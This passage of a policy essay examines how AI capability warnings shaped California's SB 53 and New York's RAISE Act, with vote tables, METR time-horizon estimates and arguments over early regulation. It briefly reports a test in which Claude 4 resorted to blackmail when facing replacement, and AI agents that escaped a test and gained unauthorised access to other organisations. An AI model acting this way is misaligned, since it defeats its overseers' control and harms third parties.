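These warnings changed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Google and OpenAI passages in its analysis for a hearing on 16 July. It argued that thresholds show how developers gauge risk and let outside experts check developers' claims. Wiener agreed that developers would have to disclose their thresholds and the results of testing against them, and tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed certain thresholds.

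This is the clearest evidence that companies' reporting influenced the text of a law, but both quoted warnings came before ASL-3. The committee's discussion of Claude 4 was instead about a test in which the model resorted to blackmail after learning that it would be replaced.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent the day after the hearing, and Google DeepMind's alert for Deep Think and OpenAI's release of GPT-5 followed in early August. The bill became weaker over the same weeks. By the time the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it again in September, it no longer required developers to report first crossings, although they still had to describe their thresholds in their frameworks. If the legislature had been responding to the announcements, it would hardly have dropped the one duty that a new announcement would have triggered.

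The votes do not suggest that the announcements won support either. The committee votes and the first Senate vote below come from FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service.

| Date in 2025 | Vote on SB 53 | Most recent announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Senate, 37–0 | Claude Opus 4, six days earlier |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee, 12–0 | Claude Opus 4 |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy Committee, 9–0 | Claude Opus 4 |
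| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee, 11–1 | GPT-5 |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy Committee, 12–1 | GPT-5 |
| 12 September | Assembly, 57–7 | GPT-5 |
| 13 September | Senate, 29–8 | GPT-5 |

Opposition grew as the announcements accumulated, but the bill also changed. The version the Senate passed in May dealt mainly with whistleblowers and the CalCompute computing cluster, and Wiener added the transparency duties in July. A senator who voted yes in May and no in September may have objected to those duties without having a view on the new models.

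The failure of SB 1047 explains SB 53's design better than the announcements do. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that when Wiener announced the July amendments, one message ended with a reassurance about liability. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, described SB 53 as turning commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law. But the release also used the companies' findings to argue for the bill, and it added the names of OpenAI and Anthropic in brackets to the passage it quoted from the working group.

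New York's sponsors used the warnings in a similar way. After the state Senate passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared the bill's safeguards to seatbelts and airbags in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). Seven weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and complained that the world was not taking the company seriously. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), Gounardes and Alex Bores replied that Altman was right and that New York should therefore enact their bill. The legislature had already passed the bill by then, and Governor Hochul signed a weaker version in December.

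The announcements may have influenced some legislators in ways that official documents don't record, but lawmakers seem to have been preparing for future dangers more than reacting to a particular model. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in 2026 that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds for reporting an incident when the law passed, Mission Local reported. The measures of 2026 were more clearly reactions, though to evidence about hacking rather than biology. Trump's executive order followed Anthropic's disclosure of what Claude Mythos Preview could do, and OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 followed the breach of Hugging Face.

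### How long the delays were

The time between the ASL-3 announcement and each rule shows how long developers could build and sell models before a particular legal duty or power existed, even when they could not rule out that a model had a dangerous capability. It does not show how quickly regulators reacted, because most of these rules were already on their way.

Whether those periods were long depends partly on how fast the models were improving. The research group METR measures this with time horizons. It gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and rates each by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model with a five-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

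Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate:

growth in time horizon = 2^(days elapsed ÷ 110)

The rate may not hold for the whole period. METR (2026) reports a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 on its earlier set of tasks, so the table gives both rates.

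| Event | Days after 22 May 2025 | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties begin, 2 August 2025 | 72 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Newsom signs SB 53, 29 September 2025 | 130 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | 224 | 4.1 times | 2.1 times |
| OpenAI discloses its role in the breach, 21 July 2026 | 425 | 15 times | 4.0 times |
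| EU enforcement powers begin, 2 August 2026 | 437 | 16 times | 4.1 times |
| California sues OpenAI, 16 November 2026 | 543 | 31 times | 5.9 times |

The true figures are probably closer to the faster rate. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which would mean roughly 19-fold growth by the time of the lawsuit. This is only a rough check, because the newer tasks are different and harder.

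The measurements behind such estimates are also imprecise. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to test the newest models properly. METR's task set in January included 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

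A longer time horizon also does not necessarily mean a more dangerous model. The progress METR measured is clearest on tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful. Hacking probably follows the fast trend more closely than biology does, because a program can check at once whether an attack worked, while a laboratory experiment may take weeks and fail for reasons nobody can identify. SecureBio's scores for OpenAI's models fit this, as they barely changed between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August.

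Nevertheless, even at the slower rate, time horizons would have doubled before SB 53 took effect and quadrupled before the Commission could fine anyone.

### The case for waiting

The best-known call to wait came in August 2024, when eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom about SB 1047. They called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and some technology executives dismissed the same concerns as science fiction, according to Mission Local. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence, but he did not dismiss the concerns and agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

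People who take the risks seriously may still want to wait, because a legislature that acts early may have to guess what to regulate, and a bad guess can be hard to undo. Singer and colleagues acknowledge in their November 2026 study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment that a premature response could entrench ineffective policies.

For example, only a handful of models had passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP when the Act became law. The code's chairs assumed when writing their chapter that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. By July 2025 they were citing estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and they warned that it might soon cover many models far from the frontier. The Commission can update the threshold, which limits the problem, but the chairs were already urging it to do so before the code took effect.

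Waiting can also produce better evidence about whether AI adds to existing dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Anthropic tried to measure this in its trial of Opus 4, which nobody could have run before the model existed.

### The case for acting before the harm

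Bores, who considers Newsom's veto a mistake, told Mission Local that national security planners prepare for an attack instead of working out a response afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly argues that evidence includes theory, modelling and historical comparison as well as past harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

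The report's main historical example is the internet. Researchers were warning about the security of networked computers in the 1970s, but policymakers mostly responded to individual incidents. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online. He could not stop it from copying itself, and within a day it had compromised between 5% and 10% of connected machines. The student was convicted, but the weaknesses remained and became far more expensive to fix once businesses and governments depended on the network.

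AI has a version of this problem because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download and modify countless models. A rule passed after such a release can restrict future models but does little about the copies already released. Bad laws are also hard to reverse, but a legislature can repeal them.

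*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, which largely matches the reasoning behind SB 53. The paper does not show that AI companies have behaved like tobacco companies, and several AI companies published the findings that legislators quoted.

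Much of the disagreement comes down to how expensive a rule is and how bad the harm could be. Ignoring the difficulty of repeal, a rule is worth adopting early if the chance of harm is greater than this:

break-even chance = yearly cost of the rule ÷ (damage × share of the damage the rule prevents)

Suppose an incident would do $1 billion in damage, the damage threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A reporting rule that cost the industry $5 million a year and prevented a tenth of that damage would pay for itself if the chance of such an incident were above 5% a year. A licensing rule that cost $400 million a year in delayed products and prevented half the damage would pay for itself only if the chance were above 80%, which is close to requiring proof that the incident will happen. But if the incident were a pandemic that did $1 trillion in damage, the same licensing rule would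 pay for itself at a chance of less than 0.1% a year.

These numbers are invented, but they help explain why people who agree on the evidence can disagree about the law. Someone who thinks a man-made pandemic is realistic will accept an expensive rule on little evidence, while someone who expects only costly hacks will not. Cheap rules that produce information are easy to justify on either view.

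### Deciding in advance what evidence would be enough

Some writers propose agreeing now on what to do if particular evidence appears, to avoid having to choose between acting early and waiting. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, set out this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer must either have specified protections in place or delay the model. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can accept the same commitment. If the danger never appears, the commitment requires little beyond testing and preparation.

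ASL-3 was a commitment of this kind, and Anthropic kept it without waiting for proof, which is a real success for the approach.

Events in 2026 exposed two weaknesses in if-then commitments. A company can rewrite the "then" part as the condition gets close, and in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not meet a threshold's safeguards. The "then" part may also be unfinished when a company needs it. In August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold, but it was still working out what that threshold required. Both problems are reasons to put such commitments into law, where a company could not change them alone.

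The duty California dropped in 2025 would have been a very modest legal version. If a model crossed one of the developer's designated thresholds for the first time, the developer would have had to tell the attorney general, but the duty would not have delayed any model. It could have led OpenAI to report GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and Astra in August, but only if the legislature had made clear that a precautionary activation counted as a crossing. Because OpenAI announced both anyway, the duty would have mattered more for a company that preferred to say nothing.

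### Which predictions came true

The claim that the risks were hypothetical has held up worst. Less than two years after the members of Congress wrote their letter, AI agents escaped a test and attacked another company without their developer's knowledge. Singer and colleagues write that such risks "have become serious, documented concerns", and expect incidents to become more frequent and consequential as models improve.

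Wiener told Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." That is fair about the kind of event he and others warned of, but not yet about its scale. SB 1047 was meant to prevent mass deaths and attacks that cripple infrastructure, and the breach of Hugging Face injured nobody. The biological attack that ASL-3 was designed to prevent has not happened either. The danger might have been smaller than feared, or the safeguards might have helped, but the lack of an attack is not enough evidence to tell which.

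Two of the letter's signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, say they do not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna argues that the federal government is the better regulator and wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the breach. This is an objection to a state acting as the regulator, and it no longer depends on the risk being hypothetical. Congress has not created such a federal regulator in the two years since the veto.

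Newsom's warning about smaller models has held up better. One of the Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real organisations was not a frontier model, so a law aimed only at the largest models would not have covered it.

The fear that early rules would entrench mistakes also proved partly right. Opponents of SB 1047 had worried about rules that were too strict, but the mistake that spread was SB 53's overly narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois adopted before any serious incident had tested it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a similar outcome with tobacco, where a weak federal warning label, introduced in 1966 after industry lobbying, blocked stronger action by the states.

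The report also predicted that if governments left the rules unclear, oversight would pass by default to the courts, which would apply older laws to the new technology. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, fits that prediction closely.

SB 1047 would have brought in audits about two years earlier and published safety plans about one year earlier. Its audits would have started in 2026, whereas Illinois will require them from 2028, and companies were publishing safety frameworks under SB 53 from January 2026. Supporters of earlier action can overstate these gains. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years, which is about right for audits but too high for safety plans.

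On this record, California had good reason in 2024 and 2025 not to write detailed technical standards into law, but much less reason to remove the parts of SB 53 that would have gathered evidence in the meantime. The July 2025 version included independent audits, reports of first threshold crossings and a broader definition of reportable incidents. It counted a loss of control that damaged property as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so it might well have covered the breach.
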